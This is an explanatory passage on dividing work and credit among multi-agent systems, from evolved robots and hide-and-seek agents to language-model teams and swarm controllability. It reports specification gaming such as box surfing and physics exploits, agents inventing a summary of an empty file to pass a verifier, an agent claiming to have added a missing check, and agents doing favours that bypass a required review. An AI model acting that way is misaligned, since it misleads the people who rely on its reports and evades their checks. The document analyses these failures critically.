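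Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer's *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* builds on a remedy called D++. D++ calculates how much the group's score would rise if imagined copies of the drone were there to help, then divides the rise by the number of copies. With one copy helping, A could lift the kit, so A receives 10 points for going there alone.

Copies don't help if the job needs different kinds of robot, so Dixit and colleagues let each robot learn which kinds of imagined partner bring a reward. They tested this on simulated rovers that had to observe targets, some of which counted only if three rovers observed them. Their method did over 40% better than choosing partners at random, and it still worked well with 15 types of rover.

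Adding imagined partners lets a unit raise its own reward without raising the group's score, which the plain difference reward prevents. A can now earn 10 points for waiting beside a kit that nobody comes to lift, when it could have searched two more squares. The method can help in early training, but the team should judge the result by the group's real score.

### Auctions and central planners

An auction or a planner avoids the problem of who goes first, because it can fill both places at the kit before any drone takes off. Suppose drones A, B and C are two, three and six minutes from the kit, and one square also needs a drone. All three bid for the kit, and the nearest bids highest, so A wins the first place. B and C bid again, and B wins the second. C then takes the square.

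In *Distributed Control of Robotic Swarms from Reactive High-level Specifications*, Chen, Sun and Kress-Gazit use an auction of this kind without an auctioneer. Each robot keeps its own estimate of the places left on each task and exchanges bids only with its neighbours. The method they build on requires an exact number of robots for each task, while their version allows a minimum and a maximum. The earlier method finishes after trying at most n(n+1)/2 assignments for n robots, or 78 for twelve drones.

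They calculate these limits in advance for the whole mission. If a subgroup will later have to split into three, for example, the auction must give it at least three robots now. They demonstrated the method in simulation and with ten small robots in a laboratory.

The auction depends on a connected network, in which any robot can send a message to any other, directly or through other robots. If a ridge cuts off four of the search drones, they may fill places that the other eight have already filled. The robots in this system also react to events only after finishing the current step of the plan.

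Simple bidding can also waste time. Suppose A is one minute from square 1 and two from square 2, while B is two minutes from square 1 and ten from square 2. Both bid for square 1, A wins, and B has to fly ten minutes to square 2. A central planner can compare complete assignments and send A to square 2 and B to square 1, so both arrive within two minutes.

Guo and colleagues' planner for temporal-logic missions, though, stops at the first plan that works instead of searching for the fastest assignment.

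A central planner is the better choice when the tasks are known, the group is small enough to plan for, and one computer can reach all the units. An auction suits similar tasks when units can reach their neighbours but not always the central computer. For the walker, the team has a list of squares and no time for training, so it should use a planner, with an auction as a backup if the link to the operator fails.

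Difference rewards are more useful when nobody can list the tasks in advance, as with traffic that changes from second to second. They need a good simulation or plenty of safe practice, and a reliable way to calculate what the group would have scored without each unit. A team can also combine the methods, for example by using rewards to train drones to search steep ground and then using a planner to assign drones to slopes.

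### Robots that came to conceal food

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) shows what can happen when units that share a space are scored separately. The experiment started with simulated robots whose controllers were random. The program then bred each new generation from the most successful robots of the previous one, with random changes.

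The experiment evolved 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at a food source and lost one if it was at a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also emit blue light without penalty, and the others could see it. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others there risked losing its place.

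The researchers selected either the best individual robots or all the robots from the best colonies. They also compared colonies of identical robots with colonies of unrelated ones. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and repeated the experiment with the blue lights disabled.

The lights helped the colonies in three of the combinations. The robots evolved to signal near the food, which attracted others, or near the poison, which usually kept others away. The exception was unrelated robots under individual selection, which amounts to scoring each robot by its own count. These robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies with no working lights.

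Selecting whole colonies was not always better, and unrelated robots selected this way did worst of all when the lights were disabled. Floreano and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in how efficiently selection worked. Credit assignment probably explains them, because a poor robot in a good colony passes on its controller along with the rest. This cannot happen in a colony of identical robots, because the colony's score measures a single controller.

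*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) traced how the concealment developed. At first the robots lit up at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so blue light was brightest there and other robots began to follow it. The light was most informative in generation 16. Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark near the food, because they had less competition. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up there.

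The light never became completely uninformative. As fewer robots lit up near the food, the others became less attracted to blue light, so a robot lost less by lighting up and selection against it weakened. In the final generations, 11.2% of the robots still had their lights on for more than half their time near the food. None of this required robots to intend to deceive, because each controller consisted of 33 evolved values and selection kept the values that scored best.

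An invented example shows how a difference reward might have changed the outcome. Five robots are feeding, including robot X. X lights up, two more robots arrive, and one of them pushes X away, leaving six feeding. X's own score falls from 1 to 0, but the group's score rises from 5 to 6. Without X, four robots would have been feeding, so X's difference reward rises from 5 − 4 = 1 to 6 − 4 = 2.

That calculation assumes the two newcomers would not have found the food without X's light. If the program deletes X from the record of the trial and leaves the others where they were, it still counts six robots feeding. X's reward is then 6 − 6 = 0, and the program has penalised the signal that helped the group. To get the right answer, the program needs to rerun the trial without X or model how the others respond to its light.

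### Hide-and-seek

Even a perfect difference reward is only as good as the group's score. In 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had to stay out of the seekers' sight. Quanta Magazine explains that the rewards depended on hiding and finding, and that agents earned nothing just for using tools.

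*Emergent Tool Use from Multiagent Autocurricula* (2020) describes six stages over roughly 500 million games. The seekers learned to chase, and the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then used ramps to get in, so the hiders moved the ramps out of reach. Next, the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters. Finally, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes in place before building.

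Box surfing was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when standing on a box. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019) explains that the simulator let an agent on top of a box move together with it while holding it. The researchers had expected the agents to build forts but not to surf. They acknowledge in OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* that they did not know their environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

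Packt Hub lists three other exploits. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running with it.

Box surfing is specification gaming, and a difference reward would not have prevented it. A surfing seeker that finds the hiders raises its team's score, so it would still receive full credit. The remedy is to correct the physics or the rules of the game.

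### Credit assignment since 2025

Recent studies deal with several cases that the basic formula handles poorly, including rewards that arrive only at the end of a long task. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this case as two linked problems, because the training program must determine both when the useful contributions occurred and which agents made them. If the walker in the invented search is found in minute 26, a drone that ruled out the stream in minute five may deserve part of the credit.

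To encourage exploration, engineers often reward a learning agent for seeing something new, but several agents may then explore the same places separately. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) instead rewards each agent for its contribution to the team's exploration. To measure this contribution, the method compares the team's combined observations with a version that replaces one agent's latest observation with its previous one, as if that agent had stood still.

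Aydeniz and colleagues tested their method in simulated tasks where several agents had to act together to earn a reward. Their agents learned faster and scored substantially higher than agents rewarded only for their own novelty, and combining the two rewards worked better still. Why the method works is less clear. Aydeniz and colleagues say that an agent earns more when its observation fits the team's joint behaviour, but their published procedure reverses the sign of that comparison before calculating the reward.

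*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes free-riding by "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem in both older learning systems and teams of language models. Some researchers try to detect these agents by measuring how much one agent's message changes what the others do next.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the difference reward directly. The training program calculates the team's reward with and without one agent, holding the others fixed, and gives that agent the difference. Suppose one agent solves a problem and a second only agrees. The team earns 1 point with or without the second agent but 0 without the solver, so the second agent receives 0 and the solver receives 1. But if both could have solved the problem alone, both receive 0, like drones A and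 B over the same two squares.

Holding the other agents fixed is also misleading when agents work in sequence. Suppose one agent writes a plan and the next writes a program from it. If the training process deletes the plan but keeps the finished program, the plan appears to have contributed nothing, which is the same mistake as deleting robot X from the record. *COSAC* (2026) gives each agent credit for its effect on later agents as well as for its direct contribution. It updates the agents from first to last and reuses the same batch of team runs, so it needs no additional reward calculations.

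These methods divide up a score without checking whether the score measures the right thing. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a verifier or task evaluator first judges the team's result, and credit is calculated from that judgement. Suppose the verifier checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, as in the experiment with the empty file. An agent that invents the missing answer raises the team's score from 0 to 1. A shared score would reward the whole team for this, while the difference reward can give that agent all the credit.

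## Dividing work among language-model agents

A better score helps only people who can train their agents. Many others use language models without training them and give written instructions to a team, which here means a group made up entirely of language-model agents. These users decide which agent splits up the task, what each agent reads before it starts, and which agent checks the result.

### How a lead agent runs a task

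Many teams have a lead agent that splits the task among other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a team, which answers questions by searching the web. In an invented example, a team organized the same way helps look for the missing walker. The rescuers have hut logbooks, phone records and bus timetables, and the operator asks the lead agent which squares the drones should search first.

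The lead agent begins by writing a plan and saving it outside the conversation, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so an unsaved plan could be lost partway through the work.

The lead agent then creates the other agents and sends each a brief, a written description of its part. In the invented errand, one agent reads the logbooks, another the phone records and another the timetables. Each has its own context window, so together they can read more than one agent could alone. Each sends back only what it found.

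Next, the lead agent compares the findings. If a logbook places the walker at a hut at two o'clock, but the phone was in a village ten kilometres away at that time, the lead agent can send another agent to find out which location is right. It repeats these rounds until it judges that it has enough information, and then writes the answer.

Early versions of the system had trouble deciding when to stop. They kept searching after they had enough information, looked endlessly for sources that did not exist, and created as many as 50 agents for a simple question. Anthropic addressed this by specifying in the lead agent's instructions how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, such as searches. A comparison gets two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten agents. These amounts limit the effort, but the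 lead agent can't use them to judge whether the answer is right.

In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent also waited for every agent in a round to finish. It could not redirect an agent mid-search, and one slow agent could delay the rest. If the timetable agent in the invented errand found in its first minute that no buses had run that day, the other two would keep reading without that information.

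### Chains, votes and shared workspaces

In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one produced. For example, one agent writes a plan, the next writes a program from it, and a third tests the program. This suits work whose steps have a fixed order, but an agent late in the chain usually sees only the previous agent's finished work, so it has little to check that work against.

Independent agents each attempt the whole task without seeing one another's work, and a program takes the most common answer. Voting can remove mistakes that the agents make separately. It works only when a program can compare the answers, so twelve agents can vote on which square to search first but not on twelve different reports. Some teams have another model pick the best answer instead.

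Agents that share a workspace read and change the same files, or exchange messages about them, and divide the work as they go. Nobody has to foresee every connection between parts of the work, but any agent can change something that another agent relies on.

A lead agent receives all the findings, so it can notice conflicts between them more easily than the other agents can. But if it misreads the operator's request, every brief it writes will repeat the mistake.

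### What a good brief contains

A good brief states the aim, the limits, what the other agents are doing, what counts as finished, and when to stop and ask. For example, a brief for the logbook agent might read: "Find every sighting of the walker after noon on Saturday, so that we can choose which squares to search first. Use only the four hut logbooks, and do not contact the family. Another agent is reading the phone records. You have finished when you have read all four books and listed each sighting with its time, place and page. If two sightings cannot both be true, stop and ask."

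Most of the evidence on what happens without such details comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 records of seven systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first read 150 records without a fixed list of failures and sorted the failures they found into 14 types. Three of them labelled the same records separately and refined the definitions until they agreed closely. A language model then labelled the full collection. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

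Adding up the shares of the 14 types shows that 44% of the recorded failures were problems of system design, 32% problems between agents, and 24% problems of checking. Cemri and colleagues did not test the effect of removing parts of briefs, so matching these failures to missing parts requires interpretation, though some matches are fairly clear.

Agents that aren't given a clear aim choose their own. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025 because their instructions didn't say what the other agents were doing.

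An agent may go on too long or stop too soon if its brief does not define when the task is complete. Of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, 15.7% were repeated steps, 12.4% were failures to recognise that a task was complete, and 6.2% were cases of stopping early.

Another 6.8% of the failures came from agents that went ahead on a wrong assumption when they could have asked. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app knew the required username format but did not pass it on. The supervising agent did not ask, and kept trying to log in until the task failed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose agents work for different people and keep some information private. It lists a similar failure, the "silent lead", and classes it as more acute in such teams.

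If the instructions leave out a limit, an agent is free to do anything that serves the aim, such as telephoning the walker's family for more sightings. Agents may still break a limit that is written down. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, for a word game that picks a new word every day "without having a fixed word bank", but the program it wrote used a fixed list. Failures to follow the task's requirements made up 11.8% of all the failures they recorded.

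### Checking that the work is done

Many of the checking agents in these systems made only superficial checks, even when instructed to be thorough. ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall objective, ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6% with the same model. Clearer descriptions of the agents' roles raised it by 9.4%.

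These systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often teams fail in late 2026. The study gives a good list of failures to look for. However, it didn't compare the teams with matching single agents, which can also repeat steps and stop early, so it can't show how many of the failures were due to using a team.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. Several models that were given a team's final answer and the correct one disagreed about what had gone wrong. When another agent reports "done", the lead agent therefore needs something it can inspect, such as the list of sightings with page numbers.

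An agent that delegates work also needs to use the results it collects. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* names "delegation without integration" as a failure that occurs both when agents work for different people and when they share a workspace and a lead agent.

### When a team beats a single agent

Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the other agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research tests. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by splitting the list among its agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

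The team also used more computing. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate test of web search, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

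To separate the two, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams that had the same budget of thinking tokens. Each question required finding several facts in turn, such as identifying a film and then finding its director's birthplace. The teams worked in chains, in parallel on separate parts, in assigned roles, in debate, or independently with a judge that picked an answer.

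With 500 thinking tokens, single agents answered 39.0% of the questions correctly, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Debating teams reached 38.0%, chains 37.6% and parallel workers 34.2%. Teams did better than single agents with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say that this is too few for either to reason usefully. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on one set, where the chain scored 66% and the single agent 60%. Gemini's budget control may have favoured the chain, because a single call tended to use far fewer thinking tokens than allowed, while several calls together used more.

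Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the messages that a team makes from C, and Y the correct answer. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then says

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer, but they cannot add any. An ideal reader of the full text would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

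Real models, unlike ideal readers, can lose track of facts in long or cluttered text, so a team may do better because each agent has less to read. The argument also assumes that the team only reworks text the single agent already has, but agents that search different websites bring in new text. Both points fit Anthropic's experience that teams work best on broad searches and on material too long for one context window.

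Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task and design. They gave every design the same tools, prompts and total computation. The table shows the success rate of single agents and how much higher or lower the rate was for two kinds of team, as a proportion of the single-agent rate.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Independent agents |
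| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% | +2% |

A program joined the independent agents' answers without a vote, so these results are not evidence against voting. Teams whose members debated did best on web searches (+9%) and office work (+6%).

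The financial tasks divided naturally. One agent could read company filings while another read the news, and the lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, an agent working alone looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the agent that did the crafting contributed anything.

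Messages also used up the budget. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, teams with a lead agent 27.7, and teams with both a lead agent and direct messages between members 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that in teams of more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each member too little for reasoning.

They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their own results contain exceptions. Debating teams gained on office work, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and teams with a lead agent lost on command-line work, where single agents managed only 34%. The relation behind the rule is also no more than suggestive under the study's stricter statistical tests. Whether the task divides into separate parts seems a better guide. (The last two rows of the table rest on only 20 tasks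 for each combination, so their smaller differences may be chance.)

More capable models may lose less performance as the number of agents grows. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested models on planning tasks for several robots or characters in the same scene. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, declined less than weaker ones.

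### Two agents on one program

Programming is a harder case because the parts of a program depend on each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from real open-source software. In each task, two agents each had to add a different new feature. The features were compatible, but both usually required changes to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent attempted both features.

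Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5% of those that did not. Agents can also agree on who edits which lines and still write code that does not work together. For example, one pair divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

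Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent explained what it was doing, but the other did not take this into account. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner was working on a separate copy and could not verify the claim. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange information, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Each agent therefore needs a brief describing what the others are doing, but some agents will not act on it.

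Organising the pair differently can remove much of the loss. *Relic* (2026) repeated 47 of these tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The single agent completed 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair organised by the researchers' own system 28. The organised pair did much better than the ordinary pair, but its two-task lead over the single agent is too small to show a real advantage. On the full benchmark, the best published team with a lead agent completed 74.4% of tasks, compared with 59.1% for the best published pair of equals.

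*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a schedule to prevent conflicts between agents' changes. Before any agent starts, each piece of work gets a list of the parts of the program it will change. Agents that run at the same time get parts that do not overlap. If one agent changes a function that another agent's code uses, the change to the function is applied first. The schedule works only if the lists are accurate and the agents change only the parts listed.

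Agents that share a workspace can also break rules in ways that an agent working alone cannot. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines whether agents do each other favours that bypass a required review. The failure rates above do not show whether teams generally obey instructions less well than single agents, because *CooperBench* measured whether the features worked, and Cemri and colleagues counted disobedience only in teams.

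### How faults build up in a chain

When the steps in a chain fail independently, their success rates multiply, as they did for the ten translated instructions. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Now add a checker after each step that catches and repairs half the faults. The chance that a fault survives falls from 5% to 2.5%, so the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.975⁵, or about 88%. In general, with n steps, a fault rate p and a checker that catches a share d of the faults, the chance of success is

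(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes similar assumptions about agents that work on separate parts of a task while a lead agent checks their work. The arithmetic is the same because one remaining fault is enough to spoil the combined result.

The checker can also introduce faults. If it repairs half the faulty steps but spoils one in 50 correct ones, each step succeeds 95.6% of the time and the whole chain about 80%, which is hardly better than having no checker.

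A checker built on the same model as the worker may catch fewer faults because the two can share gaps. If the model is wrong about how a library works, the worker will write the mistake and the checker will approve it. Both may also misread an ambiguous brief in the same way. If half the worker's faults come from shared gaps, and the checker catches none of those but half of the rest, it catches a quarter of all faults. The chain then succeeds about 83% of the time instead of 88%. A check that uses something outside the model, such as running the program or comparing a grid reference with the map, does not share these gaps.

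Between steps, clustered failures make the chain more reliable than independent ones. If several agents tend to fail together on difficult tasks and none fail on easy ones, the chain succeeds more often than the 77% expected with independent failures. If the steps always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time.

Real chains of agents can also pass on unsupported confidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain produced a confident estimate.

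A lead agent can stop such errors or spread them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how errors passed between agents. They reached most of the team quickly when the agents were densely connected or communicated through a central agent, and more slowly in decentralised teams. According to its model, an error starts to spread when

βρ > δ

where β is how readily an error passes along a link, δ is how readily an agent drops it, and ρ is a number that grows as the team adds links. Checking raises δ or lowers β. This is compatible with the better results that Kim and colleagues found for lead agents over independent ones, because their lead agents compared the reasoning before combining it. A lead agent that merely forwards what it receives would offer no such protection.

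Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. They cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53% of the tasks, so a team could fail at most about 1.9 times as many. Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents, and teams with a lead agent failed about the same number as single agents.

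### When agents vote or share their confidence

A majority vote amplifies whatever most agents tend to do. If five independent agents each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to specification gaming. If each of five agents in the earlier empty-file experiment had a hypothetical 60% chance of making up a summary instead of reporting that the file is empty, a majority would vote to submit a summary 68% of the time. If each had a 30% chance, a vote would reduce the rate to 16%. These figures assume that the agents act independently, which is unlikely for copies of one model. If they all respond to the file in the same way, voting doesn't change the result, but it makes an invented summary appear to have the support of five agents.

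Discussion before the vote can make this worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another case, in which an agent gave up a correct minority view after the others criticized it. An agent that correctly reports an empty file could back down in the same way. Shared confidence scores can also make the problem worse. If a program picks the answer with the highest stated confidence, an agent that invents a summary and claims to be 95% sure will beat one that reports the problem and claims 60%. Training that rewards agents whose answers win would then reward them for overstating their confidence.

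The two documented cases involve mistaken or unsupported estimates, not gaming. Gaming may spread in the same way, but that is an inference neither case tested. The precautions are still worth taking because they require little effort. Each agent can record its answer before it sees the others', and "this cannot be done" can count as an answer. The program should also keep the minority's reasons, so that if even one agent says the file is empty, a person or an outside check can look at it.

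## Making sure the group can be steered

A plan for dividing the work can go out of date while the units are carrying it out. In the invented search, a farmer phones to say she saw the walker near an old quarry. The operator wants to send the drones there but has no time to write separate directions for all twelve. It would be quicker to command one drone and have the others follow it.

Whether a group of drones can be steered depends on their local rules and on which drones can sense each other. An engineer can test this by calculation before take-off. A leader is a drone that takes commands from outside and influences the others, its followers, through their local rules. Control theorists call the group controllable if the leader can move the followers from any set of positions to any other. A group that is controllable in this sense is not necessarily safe or reliable.

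### Three drones in a line

In the simplest kind of group, each follower moves towards the average position of its neighbours, the units it can sense. Suppose three of the search drones fly along a straight stream, so that one number gives each drone's position in metres. For every metre between a follower and a neighbour, the follower moves towards that neighbour at one metre per minute, and the pulls of several neighbours add up. If x lists the followers' positions, x' is the rate at which they change, and u is the leader's position, then

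x' = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the followers' positions affect their own movement, and B records which followers sense the leader. To test a group with n followers, the engineer calculates these columns and sets them side by side:

[B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The rank of this array is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column can be made by scaling and adding the others. The group is controllable exactly when the rank is n. Roughly, B is the direction in which the leader pushes the followers directly, and the later columns are the directions in which that push spreads from follower to follower.

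First put the leader in the middle of the line. Each follower senses only the leader, so x₁' = u − x₁ and x₂' = u − x₂. This gives

A = [[−1, 0], [0, −1]], B = (1, 1), AB = (−1, −1)

AB is B with the signs reversed, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1, and controlling two followers requires rank 2. Subtracting one equation from the other removes u, so the gap between the followers shrinks at the same rate wherever the leader goes. Followers that start 100 metres apart are 37 metres apart after one minute and 14 after two. The operator can move the pair along the stream but cannot choose a separate destination for each follower.

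Now put the leader at one end. Follower 1 senses the leader and follower 2, while follower 2 senses only follower 1:

A = [[−2, 1], [1, −1]], B = (1, 0), AB = (−2, 1)

Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the group is controllable. The leader can separate the followers because its pull reaches follower 2 through follower 1, and so arrives later.

Suppose all three drones start at the same point on the stream, at different heights. The operator wants follower 1 to be 10 metres upstream after one minute and follower 2 to be back at the start. The leader can do this by jumping 20 metres downstream and then flying upstream, ending 70 metres upstream of the start. This draws both followers downstream at first, then pulls follower 1 ahead while follower 2 is still catching up.

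The followers are in those positions only for a moment. Follower 2 senses a neighbour 10 metres upstream and flies towards it. Under this rule, the followers come to rest only where the leader is, so the operator can bring them into the arrangement but can't keep them there.

### Why symmetry takes control away

With the leader in the middle, the two followers are mirror images of each other. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) prove more generally, in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, that a group is uncontrollable if its network is symmetric about the leader. A network is symmetric in this sense if some of the followers could trade places without changing any link, including the links to the leader. Symmetry prevents control because the leader pulls equally on these followers. A ring with a single leader is therefore never controllable, since its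 two halves mirror each other.

Removing the symmetry does not always restore control. Suppose all eleven followers in the search can sense the leader. The leader then pulls on all of them in the same way, and the rank is 1 however the followers are linked to each other. Rahmani and colleagues use a network of this kind to show that a group can be uncontrollable without being symmetric. A leader that every follower can sense probably gathers the group faster, but it can't spread the group out. If every drone senses every other, eleven of the twelve would have to be leaders for the group to be controllable.

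A line with the leader at one end is controllable whatever its length. Rahmani and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that a line with an even number of units is controllable wherever the leader is. In a line of six with the leader second, the rank is 4, but controlling the five followers requires a rank of 5. If all six units start together, the positions of the two followers at the ends of the line always add up to the same total as those of the third and fourth units, and no command can change that. A line of twelve with the leader second is also uncontrollable. An engineer should run the test on the actual network rather than judge by its shape.

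An uncontrollable group may still get close to its target positions if its units are interchangeable. Twu (2012), in *Control of Multi-Agent Networks*, gives an example with three followers, two of which the leader cannot separate. The followers should cover positions 1, 9 and 10. If the inseparable pair is assigned 1 and 9, its best position is 5, and the squared errors add up to 32. If the pair is assigned 9 and 10, its best position is 9.5, and the total falls to 0.5. Finding the best assignment is easy for three followers, but Twu proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

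### What a positive test leaves open

The test gives only a yes or no answer, and a group that passes may still be impractical to steer. In the example with the leader at the end of the line, suppose the operator allows six seconds instead of a minute. The same kind of path now has the leader jump 200 metres downstream and finish 430 metres upstream, so it has to fly at more than 100 metres per second. Rahmani and colleagues prove that a controllable group can gather at one point arbitrarily fast, but their proof assumes no limits on the leader's movement.

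Controlling a nearly symmetric group also takes a lot of effort. Twu notes that small differences between units can make more positions reachable, but probably only with "extraordinary amounts of control effort". For instance, if the leader is back in the middle of three drones and one follower responds 1% more strongly than the other, the rank rises from 1 to 2, so the group passes the test. But if the drones start together and the operator wants the followers 10 metres apart, the leader's path has to span at least 2.7 kilometres of stream, however much time it has.

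The test also assumes that the links stay the same. With the leader at the end of the line, if the two followers lose sight of each other, the rank falls from 2 to 1 and the leader can no longer affect follower 2. A leader that flies 70 metres ahead might itself break a link by going out of range. *Leader localization in multi-agent systems subject to failure*, by Jafari, Ajorlou and Aghdam, proposes p-link controllability to measure how well control withstands the loss of links, and q-agent controllability to measure how well it withstands the loss of units. For a search in hill country, where ridges block radio signals, these measures are a better basis for choosing leaders than the plain test.

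The equation is linear, so twice the distance always produces twice the speed. Real drones do not behave linearly, because they have a top speed, dodge each other at close range and stop sensing each other beyond some distance. The rule that made the invented drones hover above the ridge is not linear either, because it switches on at 50 metres. In these cases, a positive result holds at best for small movements around conditions that the equation describes well.

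### Commanding leaders or everyone

An operator who commands only the leaders can send few messages, and the followers don't need a link to the operator. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) compares several kinds of leadership in models of flocking groups. In some versions, units switched to a different behaviour when a leader came near. A person could steer these groups effectively, but the switching changed which units influenced which. Without switching, the group kept its structure, but it needed more than one leader to steer it and was at risk of breaking up.

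Goodrich and colleagues also tried "stakeholders", units that follow the operator's commands but still respond to their neighbours. In some types of group, stakeholders kept their influence better than leaders that ignored the other units, probably because such leaders can leave their followers behind.

The operator can also broadcast the same command to every unit. This doesn't depend on links between the units, and the operator can still reach the group if any one unit is lost. But identical units respond to the same command in the same way, so a simple broadcast can only move the group as a whole, not arrange the units within it. A leader that every unit can sense has the same weakness. A drawn target distribution avoids it because each unit takes account of where the group has already been.

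In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested broadcasting with 21 operators. Each operator guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area containing 40 hidden targets, choosing a heading and sending it to all the robots at once. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together, so the operator had to keep the robots close to each other. With no communication delay, operators found an average of 19.86 targets.

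### Changing the rules or the surroundings

Operators in the same experiment could also switch on a spacing rule, which made robots move away from neighbours closer than 1.5 metres and towards neighbours more than 3 metres away. Walker and colleagues sorted the results into three equal groups by how often the operator switched the rule on after giving a heading. Where operators used it most, the swarm was better connected but strayed further from the ordered heading. Where they used it least, the robots agreed on a heading after 74% of the orders, more often than in the other groups, but the swarm covered less ground. The number of targets found did not differ between the groups.

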